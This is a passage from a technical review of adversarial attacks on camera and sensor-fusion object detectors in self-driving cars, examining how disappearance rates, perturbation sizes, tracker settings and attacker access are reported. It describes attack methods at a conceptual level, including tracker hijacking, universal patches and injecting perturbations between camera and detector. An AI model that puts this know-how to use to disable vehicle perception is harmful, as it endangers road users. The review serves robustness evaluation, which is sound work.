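| Projected gradient descent, ε = 1 to 4 | 28.18 | 50.19 | 51.09 | 70.73 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ε = 4 to 16 | 22.81 | 49.88 | 45.18 | 70.84 |

Training included the first two attacks but not the third. Clean scores rose slightly, and the main drawback was lower speed, which fell from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second on BEVFormer. The add-on also remained effective under long attacks. When every frame in a 50-frame sequence was attacked with projected gradient descent, the segmentation score of a simpler model fell only from 31.47% to 30.84%.

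On these figures, RESBev removes almost all the damage, and BEVFusion scores about as well under attack as it normally does on clean images. But the paper doesn't say whether the attacks were computed through RESBev or only on the original model, and its segmentation results suggest they were computed only on the original model. As the attack bound ε rose from 1 to 2 to 4, projected gradient descent lowered the undefended BEVFormer's score from 26.08% to 18.57% to 11.39%. With RESBev, the score stayed at about 38.9%. On SimpleBEV, the defended score rose from 30.84% to 32.42%, although a well-optimised adaptive attack should never do less damage with a larger bound.

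The detection scores may also reflect weak attacks, because the attack losses described in the RESBev paper all target segmentation. The undefended BEVFormer kept an average NDS of 28.18% under projected gradient descent, although Zhu and colleagues had reduced its mAP to 1.6% with ε = 1. A more informative test would attack the detector's confidence scores and compute the gradients through both of RESBev's networks.

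## What the reported success figures measure

The fall in AVOD's disappearance rate from 0.94 to 0.63 under adversarial training is easy to interpret because one team measured both numbers the same way. Figures from different teams are much harder to compare because the teams use different measures, and an attack can look strong on one and weak on another. Park and colleagues count vehicles that vanish, Chow and colleagues report mAP, and Cheng and colleagues report a car's mean score. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists the fall in mAP, the fall in correctly detected objects and the share of objects missed completely as three separate measures.

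### Ten cars and four measures

Suppose a scene contains ten cars and the detection threshold is 0.5. This invented table gives the highest score of any box for each car, before and after an attack:

| Car | Clean score | Score after attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Still detected |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.65 | Box displaced below the IoU limit |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.45 | Vanished |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.40 | Vanished |
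| 5 | 0.80 | 0.35 | Vanished |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.30 | Vanished |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.15 | Vanished |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Vanished |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Missed before the attack |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Missed before the attack |

The detector found eight cars in the clean image, and six of those vanished, so the success rate is 75%. If the displaced box also counts as a success, the rate is 87.5%. Here is the same attack on all four measures:

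| Measure | Result | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of detected cars that vanish | 75% | Cars that lost their box | Displaced boxes, new false boxes |
| Fall in recall | 0.8 to 0.1 | Real cars without a matching box | Whether the box vanished or moved |
| Fall in mAP | 1.0 to about 0.8 | Errors in the whole ranking of boxes | Which kind of error occurred, and whether scores crossed the threshold |
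| Fall in mean confidence | 0.81 to 0.39 | The average score of the eight detected cars | How many cars fell below the threshold |

The mAP falls only slightly because AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size, and evaluators usually rank boxes down to a very low score. If nothing else in the scene produces a box, the displaced box is the only error in the ranking after the attack, so AP stays high even though the detector now reports only two boxes.

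The mean confidence depends on which boxes the evaluator includes. Averaging only the two boxes still on the final list gives 0.73, which makes the attack look almost harmless.

Some papers report misses as a share of all real objects. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a paper on attacks against detectors for radar images, reports this share alongside mAP. In the ten-car scene the share is 90%, but it includes two cars that the detector missed before the attack.

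Changing the threshold changes the result as well, although the scores stay the same:

| Threshold | Detected before | Vanished | Displaced | Success, vanished only | Success, displaced included | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 44% | 0.9 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 75% | 87.5% | 0.8 to 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 86% | 86% | 0.7 to 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.7, car 2 changes from displaced to vanished because its box scores too low. Park and colleagues don't report the threshold or the matching rule behind their 94.17%, so it isn't clear how they would have counted such a car.

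### Low mAP without disappearance

A low mAP can also overstate how often objects disappear. *BadDet+* (2026) studies backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the detector fails when a chosen trigger appears. It re-examined an earlier attack whose designers had judged it by mAP. On Faster R-CNN, the attack lowered mAP to 3.75% but removed the object in only 44% of attempts. On FCOS, a one-stage detector, mAP was 4.89% and the success rate was 29%.

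Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, describe two ways a patch can lower both mAP and recall without fully hiding a pedestrian. The patch may split the pedestrian's box into several smaller ones, none of which overlaps the pedestrian enough to count as a correct detection, or it may leave one box that covers only the upper body. Cao and colleagues argue that a self-driving car would still slow down in either case, so they count a person as hidden only if no reported box touches them at all.

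The choice of measure can change which attack looks stronger. Cao and colleagues compared their patch with an older one called T-SEA, training and testing both on a small version of YOLOv3. Their patch reduced mAP further, to 3.21% compared with 10.83% for T-SEA, and had a higher conventional success rate, 92.09% compared with 85.28%. But under Cao and colleagues' own stricter rule for success, T-SEA had the higher rate, 80.09% compared with 75.34%.

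The argument about braking is reasonable for a box in a photograph that still covers part of a pedestrian, but less convincing for a 3D box that has moved into another lane. However, 3D benchmarks can also count harmless shifts as misses. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, and if the box around a 4-metre car slides forward by 0.71 metres, its IoU is (4 − 0.71)/(4 + 0.71) = 0.70. A slightly larger error counts as a missed car, though it would hardly matter for braking.

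The stricter rule is also unusual in that it scores whole images, counting an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. *DETOUR* (2026), another study of backdoor attacks, requires the detector to miss every object of the chosen class. The attack on the ten cars succeeds under the "at least one" rule but fails under the "every" rule. If an attack hid each of eight cars independently with a probability of 75%, it would hide at least one almost every time, but all eight only 10% of the time.

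### How large was the change?

Park and colleagues succeeded almost as often with spoofing as with disappearance, but spoofing required an L2 distortion of over 1.3 per pixel, compared with a median of roughly 0.28 for disappearance. The success rates reflect little of that difference because neither attack had a fixed limit on distortion. For attacks without such a limit, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends reporting distortion instead of success rate.

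A distortion figure also needs a norm, a pixel scale and an area. Suppose that a car covers 10,000 of the 466,240 pixels in a KITTI image, and an attack changes each of its colour values by 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. All of these figures describe that one perturbation:

| How the change is measured | Value |
|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0-to-255 scale | 2 |
| L-infinity, 0-to-1 scale | 0.0078 |
| L2, 0-to-255 scale | 346 |
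| L2, 0-to-1 scale | 1.36 |
| Root mean square over the car, 0-to-255 scale | 2 |
| Root mean square over the whole image, 0-to-255 scale | 0.29 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of nearly seven because most of the image hasn't changed. Park and colleagues don't say which area their 0.28 covers. If they averaged over the whole image, the changes on the vehicles could be much larger.

Even a well-defined ε gives only one point on a curve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that success at a few chosen bounds may not represent an attack's full behaviour, and recommends plotting success against ε. To draw the curve, the researcher finds the smallest bound ε_i at which each object i vanishes, for example by binary search. The success rate at any bound ε is then:

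S(ε) = (number of objects with ε_i ≤ ε) / (number detected in the clean images)

Which detector looks more robust can depend on the perturbation bound ε. Zhu and colleagues found that DETR3D had a higher mAP than BEVDet at ε = 0.1 but a lower one at ε = 1. A curve of mAP against ε can show such a change in ranking, which a single point would miss.

The AVOD attack searches for a small perturbation for each vehicle, so its results could have been used to plot a similar curve of success rate against L2 distortion. The published median gives one point on that curve. If the median covers only successful attacks, about 47% of vehicles (half of 94.17%) vanished at a distortion of 0.28 or less. The median doesn't show how many would have vanished at 0.1.

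*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that any such curve is an estimate, because it depends on attacks that may not find the smallest perturbation. A better attack could hide the same object with less distortion, so the true success rate at a given ε may be higher than measured. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* also recommends plotting success against the number of iterations, which can show whether an attack stopped too early.

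### From one frame to a second of video

Park and colleagues drew their samples at random, so their 94% is a success rate for single frames. If an attack succeeded in 94% of frames and each frame were independent, the chance of hiding an object for a full second of video at 30 frames per second would be 0.94³⁰, or about 16%.

However, the results in successive frames are probably not independent. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same car at nearly the same distance in the same light, so an attack that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next. A per-frame rate of 94% is compatible with two extremes. If the same 94% of cars vanish in every frame and the other 6% never do, the chance of thirty detector misses in a row is 94%. If the attack instead fails at even intervals on every car, about once every 17 frames, no car ever vanishes for a full second.

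The number of consecutive misses an attacker needs depends on the tracker, the software that links detections across frames and predicts where each object will be next. Detectors often miss objects briefly without any attack, so a tracker keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used recommended settings for 30 frames per second. Its tracker starts a track after 6 consecutive detections and deletes it after 60 frames without a match, so a car that disappears from the detector's list stays tracked for two more seconds.

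Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate of over 98%, which they derive from 59/60. If frames are independent, an attack that succeeds in 59/60 of them has only a 36% chance of causing 60 misses in a row. An even chance would require a success rate of about 98.9%. At 94%, the chance would be 2.4%.

Other trackers delete a track after far fewer missed frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists settings of 6 missed frames for Baidu Apollo and 5 for Autoware.AI. If an attack had a 94% chance of success in each frame, independent of the others, it would have a 69% chance of succeeding in six consecutive frames and deleting the track at Apollo's setting.

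An attacker can also exploit the tracker. Jia and colleagues designed a patch that removes a car's box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the patch stops working, the real car may be too far from the predicted position to match its old track. If so, it stays untracked until the detector has found it six times, which takes 0.2 seconds, while the false track can last for two seconds.

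Jia and colleagues tested two attacks on object tracking by altering 20 video clips recorded from cars, using YOLOv3 as the detector. Moving the detected box to hijack the track succeeded nearly every time when the attack fooled the detector for three consecutive frames. Removing the box succeeded at most about 25% of the time, even in longer attacks of fewer than 60 frames. Success meant that the real car no longer matched any existing track after the attack, so the test didn't measure crashes. But it does show that moving the box, which a strict disappearance count leaves out, can disrupt tracking more than removing it.

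Wrong labels can also break a track. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" in nuScenes data. After half a second, the tracker discarded the car's original track and the history needed to predict its movement. The researchers inserted the wrong label directly instead of producing it with an attack, so the result shows only what happens after an attack succeeds.

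### Missed stop signs and missed stops

Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a car drives past a stop sign when an attack hides the sign from its detector. They printed signs for five published attacks on four detectors and filmed them from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They ran a driving simulation that randomly dropped detections at the rate measured for each distance. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's route planner and standard controllers. Although the attacks' average success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, the car stopped correctly in every run, with ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

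The 71.2% turns out to be a poor measure of the attack. These are the detection rates for YOLO v2, the detector it came from:

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected (%) | Altered sign detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100 | 58.2 |
| 5–10 m | 100 | 90.0 |
| 10–15 m | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| 15–20 m | 31.3 | 34.6 |
| 20–45 m | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |

The success rate is the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged across nine distance ranges. Five of those ranges are beyond 20 metres, where the detector never found even the unaltered sign. The same calculation for the unaltered sign gives a "success rate" of 66.4%, so the attack added less than five percentage points. It lowered the detection rate only within 10 metres of the sign.

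Distance also matters because a car must detect the sign while it still has room to brake. In an evaluation of one attack on YOLOv3, the braking distance at 30 mph was about 15 metres, and the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. The tracker therefore kept track of the sign long enough for the car to stop.

When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the distances that affect braking, the average success rate on YOLOv5 rose from 41.0% to 62.3%. At 35 mph, the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line rose from 0% to 100%, because the attack succeeded in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph, the car could start braking closer to the line and still stop, and even a further improved version of the attack made it cross the line in only 10% of runs.

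The violation rate also depends on the tracker setting and how hard the car brakes. With Apollo's tracker setting, the original YOLOv5 attack caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph when the car braked at 3.4 m/s², but in none when it braked at 6.0 m/s². With Autoware's setting, the attack caused violations in 50% of runs at 3.4 m/s² and in none at 6.0 m/s². The attack's per-frame success rate was the same in all four cases.

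These results don't show that ordinary disappearance attacks are harmless. Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%. The simulation also dropped detections independently within each distance range, which breaks up long sequences of misses and may preserve tracks that would otherwise be lost. When Wang and colleagues tested an existing adversarial T-shirt pattern against YOLOv3, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 0% of runs at 25 mph, 50% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph.

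All of these tests used patches and camera-only detectors, so they provide little evidence of how a raw-pixel attack on a fused detector would affect a drive. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation were evaluated with sensor fusion. They also warn that the simplified systems in many studies leave out safeguards found in real driving software. In their own analysis, they treat an attack that succeeds in under 90% of frames as unable to cause errors reliably in every frame. The AVOD attack would meet that cutoff, but the cutoff is the researchers' judgement and doesn't replace a test on video.

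### What a comparable figure needs

Two disappearance rates are comparable only if readers can tell how the researchers counted, how much they changed the image and what happened over time. A report therefore needs to give:

- the number of objects detected in the clean images, with the detection threshold and matching rule;
- separate counts of vanished, displaced and relabelled objects, and of new false boxes;
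- the size of the perturbation, with its norm, pixel scale and area, preferably as a curve of success against ε;
- for video, the lengths of the runs of missed frames, both with and without the attack;
- for driving tests, the tracker settings, speed, braking and outcome of each run.

Two recent studies show how to measure attack success over time. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks AI driving models, subtracts the errors that occur without an attack and counts an attack as successful only if the remaining error is high on average over several consecutive steps. *AdROD* (2026) counts missed and marginal stops separately in a simulated stop-sign test and varies the car's speed and how often its detector runs.

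A usable result for the ten-car scene could be as short as one sentence: "With the threshold and the IoU limit both at 0.5, six of the eight detected cars vanished and one box moved, and no colour value changed by more than 2 out of 255."

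## What the white-box attacker is assumed to know and control

A disappearance rate also depends on how much access the researchers gave the attacker. Park and colleagues hid 94.17% of vehicles from AVOD when they fitted a new perturbation to every image, but only 64.03% with their universal patch. Both attacks are white-box, but that term doesn't specify whether the attacker can see the boxes that NMS deletes, has the current image and LiDAR scan, has time to compute a perturbation for each frame, or can change every pixel.

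### The same label for different attackers

Three of the experiments on fused detectors grant quite different kinds of access:

| Assumption | AVOD, raw-pixel attack | YOLOv4, white-box attacks | Six fused detectors, patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boxes before NMS | Withheld | Not stated, but the training loss normally uses them | Loss uses the scores of detected objects |
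| Image and matching LiDAR scan | From the frame under attack | From the frame under attack, with the correct boxes | From earlier frames of the same scene |
| Computing time | New perturbation per sample, time not given | New perturbation per frame, time not given | About 3.1 hours per patch, reused across frames |
| Pixels the attacker can change | Any, or those inside a mask | Any, or those inside car boxes | Those under the patch |

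Withholding the boxes is an odd restriction on an attacker who has the weights. Anyone with a copy of AVOD can run it and read every candidate box. They can also loosen NMS on that copy, as Xie and colleagues did with Faster R-CNN, without touching the detector in the car. Park and colleagues' attacker must use the greedy algorithm instead. The restriction is probably unrealistic, but it makes the 94% more convincing, since an attacker who could see all the boxes could do at least as well.

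The attack by Wang and colleagues on YOLOv4 maximises the error relative to annotated boxes, so the attacker needs annotations for the image being attacked. These don't exist for live images from a moving car. The attacker could instead use the detector's own output on the clean image, which would usually be close to what an annotator would draw.

"Image-only" describes what the attacker changes, but the attacker may need to read more than the image. AVOD's score depends on both sensors, so the best change to the image depends on the LiDAR scan too. Someone who controlled only the camera's data would have to guess the scan or find a perturbation that works with many scans.

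Computation time is a further obstacle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attack on AVOD tries eight values of λ with 50 passes through the network for each, and that each pass takes 0.05 seconds. The attack would then take 20 seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 280 metres. The perturbation would be ready long after the frame it was meant for.

### Is an image-only attacker more realistic?

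Park and colleagues change only the image, which they say assumes "a less powerful and more realistic attacker". This attacker is certainly less powerful than one who can alter both the image and the LiDAR scan within the same limits, because the second attacker could leave the scan alone and run the same image attack. It is less clear whether this attacker is weaker than one who can alter only the LiDAR scan, since each can change data that the other cannot.

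The argument that this attacker is realistic rests on physical attacks. Park, Chen and Mao argue that changing an image is much easier in the real world than fooling a LiDAR sensor. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that a printed patch is cheap, whereas earlier attacks on LiDAR needed laser equipment or industrial 3D printers.

Unlike a patch, the raw-pixel attack can change any pixel in the image, even in the sky. Nobody can do that by putting something on the road, so the attacker needs access to the image data before it reaches the detector. If that access comes from controlling the car's computer, it looks arbitrary to assume the attacker can change only images, because the same person might be able to alter the LiDAR data or delete a detected car from the detector's output. The assumption fits best if the attacker controls only the camera or its connection.

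### Attacks without the weights

An attacker without the weights can compute a perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Park, Chen and Mao said in 2020 that they were testing such transfer and designing a black-box attack, but the 2021 paper reports neither, so it isn't known whether the AVOD attack transfers.

Transferred image perturbations did less damage than white-box ones to Wang and colleagues' YOLOv4 models, even though the transfer test favoured the attacker. The models shared most of their design and were trained on the same Waymo data, so the attacker knew nearly everything about them except the weights.

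An attacker who can send images to the target and see its output doesn't need a substitute. When the output includes confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring the effect on the score. For a KITTI image, that would take about 1.4 million queries, or 13 hours at 30 queries a second. Many query attacks instead try random changes to groups of pixels and keep the ones that help.

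*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) introduces BlackCAtt, which narrows the search by masking parts of the image to find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the detection on its own, then altering only those pixels. On COCO images, 62% of these sets extended beyond the object's box, and changing only the pixels outside the box sometimes made the detection vanish.

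BlackCAtt can work from boxes and labels alone. Under a limit on visible change, its best variants removed the detection from over 30% of images on YOLOv11, compared with about 10% for random noise around the edge of the box. Navaratnarajah and colleagues also ran versions that use confidence scores and compared them with two existing query attacks, Square Attack and Sparse-RS:

| Attack on YOLOv11 | Limit on the change | Average queries | Detections removed (%) |
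|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | L2 of 4/255, scaled for image size | 274 | 27.7 |
| BlackCAtt | L2 of 4/255, scaled for image size | 261 | 22.8 |
| Sparse-RS | 0.5% of the image | 432 | 76.9 |
| Sparse-RS on BlackCAtt's pixels | 0.5% of the image | 268 | 64.1 |
| BlackCAtt, sparse version | 0.5% of the image | 133 | 58.2 |

The 0.5% limit covers how much of the image changes but not how much each value changes, so the high success rates in the lower rows don't come from faint perturbations. The query counts also leave out the roughly 2,125 queries that BlackCAtt needs to find its pixels. With those included, the sparse version takes about 2,260 queries per image, five times as many as Sparse-RS, and removes fewer detections, but its changes are much less visible. An attacker can also reuse the set of pixels for several attacks on the same image.

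Every image in this test contained exactly one detection, and the detectors used only a camera, so the results don't show how many queries an attack on a fused detector would need. It is also unclear who could send hundreds of chosen images to a car. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a debug interface, or that a car owner could watch how the dashboard displays an altered sign. A dashboard would probably show only a label, and testing thousands of altered signs that way would be very slow.

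Access to gradients isn't always an attacker's main advantage. Zimmer and colleagues attacked traffic signs with infrared patterns using only output scores, yet their success rate was up to 20.47% higher than those of two earlier attacks, one of which had direct access to gradients. They attribute this to greater freedom in the shape and position of their patterns, which suggests that having few possible changes to make can limit an attacker more than not knowing the model's weights.

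### One perturbation for many frames

With a perturbation that works on many images, the attacker has no time limit and doesn't need to see the current frame. Park and colleagues trained their universal patch on AVOD's validation set in 25 passes through the images, but they don't say whether they kept separate vehicles for testing. If they didn't, the 64.03% result may overstate how well the patch works on new vehicles.

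Cheng and colleagues fitted a road patch to recordings of an intersection, then tested it there on new frames with different pedestrians. BEVFusion-PKU's AP for pedestrians fell from 0.457 to 0.184. They also tested in a driving simulator, where the drop ranged from 53% to 66% across four times of day. This attacker needs the model's weights and earlier camera and LiDAR recordings from the same place, but not the live LiDAR scan.

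A small perturbation spread over the whole image can also work when the attacker doesn't have access to the current frame. In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) trained a single perturbation (ε = 8) on one simulated driving map and added it to images from six others. With the perturbation added, the YOLO detector output an average of 346 boxes per image on the training map and between 25 and 100 on the others. The perturbation still worked on new maps, but much less strongly.

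These figures count false boxes, so we can't use them to estimate how many cars a similar perturbation would hide. An attacker can also remove boxes by minimising the same loss instead of maximising it, but Wu and colleagues didn't report results for that version.

They also found that a perturbation can sometimes be computed for each image in real time. Their image-specific attack ran at 12.44 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, faster than the 10 frames a second of their driving data. Because neighbouring frames are so alike, they suggest starting from the previous frame's perturbation and taking a single step. However, their target was a camera-only YOLO detector, which runs quickly. The AVOD attack's repeated searches would be much harder to fit into a tenth of a second.

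### Changing images between the camera and the detector

Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can add a perturbation to images after they leave the camera and before they reach the detector, without breaking into the computer that runs the detector. This makes the raw-pixel attacker more plausible, because the attacker can change every pixel without controlling the detector's final output. Unlike a printed pattern, the perturbation isn't distorted by viewing angle.

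The demonstration used a USB camera, not a production car, and the attacker needed physical access to the equipment and a known model to fit the perturbation to. Against a fused detector, such an attacker would see the camera's images but might not see the LiDAR scans, a weaker position than Park and colleagues assume. A universal perturbation trained with many recorded scans would suit this attacker better, but none of these experiments tested a faint universal perturbation on a fused detector.

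### What a camera does to a printed pattern

An attacker who can't reach the image data has to put a pattern in front of the lens, and the camera then alters how the pattern appears in the image. The sensor's raw measurements pass through an image signal processor, which fills in missing colour values, reduces noise and corrects the white balance. Manufacturers design these steps differently, so two cameras can record the same pattern with different pixel values. An attacker who changes the finished image avoids this problem because the processing has already happened.

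Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, photographed people carrying printed patches with two ordinary cameras and four phones. They took 20 pictures per patch with each device and ran YOLOv5 on them. The patches are large and visible, so the results concern physical patterns in general, not faint perturbations:

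| Patch | Success by camera (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 on all six | 0 |
| T-SEA | 0 to 5 | 1 |
| AdvPatch | 0 to 35 | 18 |
| Wei and colleagues, no camera model | 55 to 85 | 70 |
| Wei and colleagues, camera model with no opposing optimisation | 50 to 80 | 68 |
| Wei and colleagues, full method | 90 to 100 | 96 |

AdvPatch hid the person in 35% of the Canon pictures but in none of the iPhone pictures, so testing with only one camera could easily give a misleading result. To make a patch that works on all the cameras, Wei and colleagues trained a network to imitate camera processing with six adjustable settings. They alternated between changing the patch to hide people better and changing the settings to expose them. Adding the network alone didn't help, since the average success rate was 70% without it and 68% with it. Training the patch against the settings that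 weakened it most raised the rate to 96%.

Wei and colleagues' digital tests don't support their conclusion that camera processing naturally weakens attacks. Under four simulated camera settings, AdvPatch succeeded 23% to 38% of the time, compared with 20% on the original images. The success rate of their own patch rose from 54% to between 57% and 74%. Even random noise did slightly better under every setting. The experiments do show that results vary widely between cameras.

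Zimmer and colleagues argue that nobody can feasibly obtain the images from an approaching car's camera in real time, so a physical pattern has to work across cameras and detectors. The raw-pixel attack, by contrast, fits one perturbation to one exact image.

### Should tests assume so much access?

The main reason to test with full access is that secrets leak. If a detector is safe only while its weights are private, one stolen copy or dishonest employee removes the protection from every car that uses it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends assuming that the attacker knows how a defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. This assumption especially suits detectors like AVOD, whose code is already public.

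White-box tests also cover weaker attackers, because a white-box attacker can apply any perturbation that a black-box attacker could within the same ε, and has a better way to find it. If a thorough white-box search finds no perturbation that works, a search with less information is unlikely to find one.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) object in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics. They want researchers to consider what resources an attack takes and whether an easier one would achieve the same goal. For a car, the easier attack might be to cover the camera or shine a bright light into it. Navaratnarajah and colleagues object more narrowly to giving the attacker access to a detector's hidden layers, which they call "a generous, and unnatural, attack model".

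Simple attacks don't always achieve the same result as a disappearance attack. Zimmer and colleagues note that blinding a camera disables the whole vision system and requires precise aim at a moving vehicle. The vehicle can also identify a blank image as a fault more easily than an ordinary-looking image in which the detector has missed one car. In addition, the person who uses a pattern needn't be the one who computed it. Once someone has trained a universal patch, others can print it without knowing how to compute one.

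These replies justify white-box research, but they don't show that the attacks are likely. The assumed attacker also matters for defences, since training against changes to the full image often made Wang and colleagues' fused detectors worse. Assuming full access is sensible for finding out whether a weakness exists, but deciding which weakness to fix first also requires estimating who could exploit it and with what resources.

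### Why success and failure prove different things

A detector is robust on an image x, for a given car and bound ε, if the following holds:

for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: max over b in B of s_b(x + δ) ≥ τ

Here B contains every candidate box that could represent the car. A single perturbation that hides the car disproves this statement, whether the attacker found it with gradients, queries or luck, because the weakness is in the detector. An attacker's access affects only whether they can find the perturbation and deliver it.

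A failed attack shows only that one search found no successful perturbation. With ε = 8 and whole-number pixel values, each colour value in a KITTI image has up to 17 options, so the number of possible perturbations has about 1.7 million digits. An attack that tries thousands of them leaves almost all untested. Gradients make the search far better than guessing, but they can still lead it to a point where no small step helps, even if a successful perturbation exists elsewhere.

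BlackCAtt can miss an attack that would have worked. It attacks one set of pixels that is sufficient for a detection, but an image may contain several such sets. If the detector still finds the object from another set, the attack fails, though changing both might have succeeded. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that this explains some of BlackCAtt's failures.

They also found that RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR, was the most robust of their three detectors. In a preliminary test, single-step changes removed its detections at most 0.10% of the time, compared with 7.8% for YOLO. White-box attacks have lowered the mAP of several other transformer detectors to below 5%, so this result doesn't show that transformer detectors in general are safe from small changes. RT-DETR may be more robust than those models, but someone would have to try a stronger attack on it to find out.
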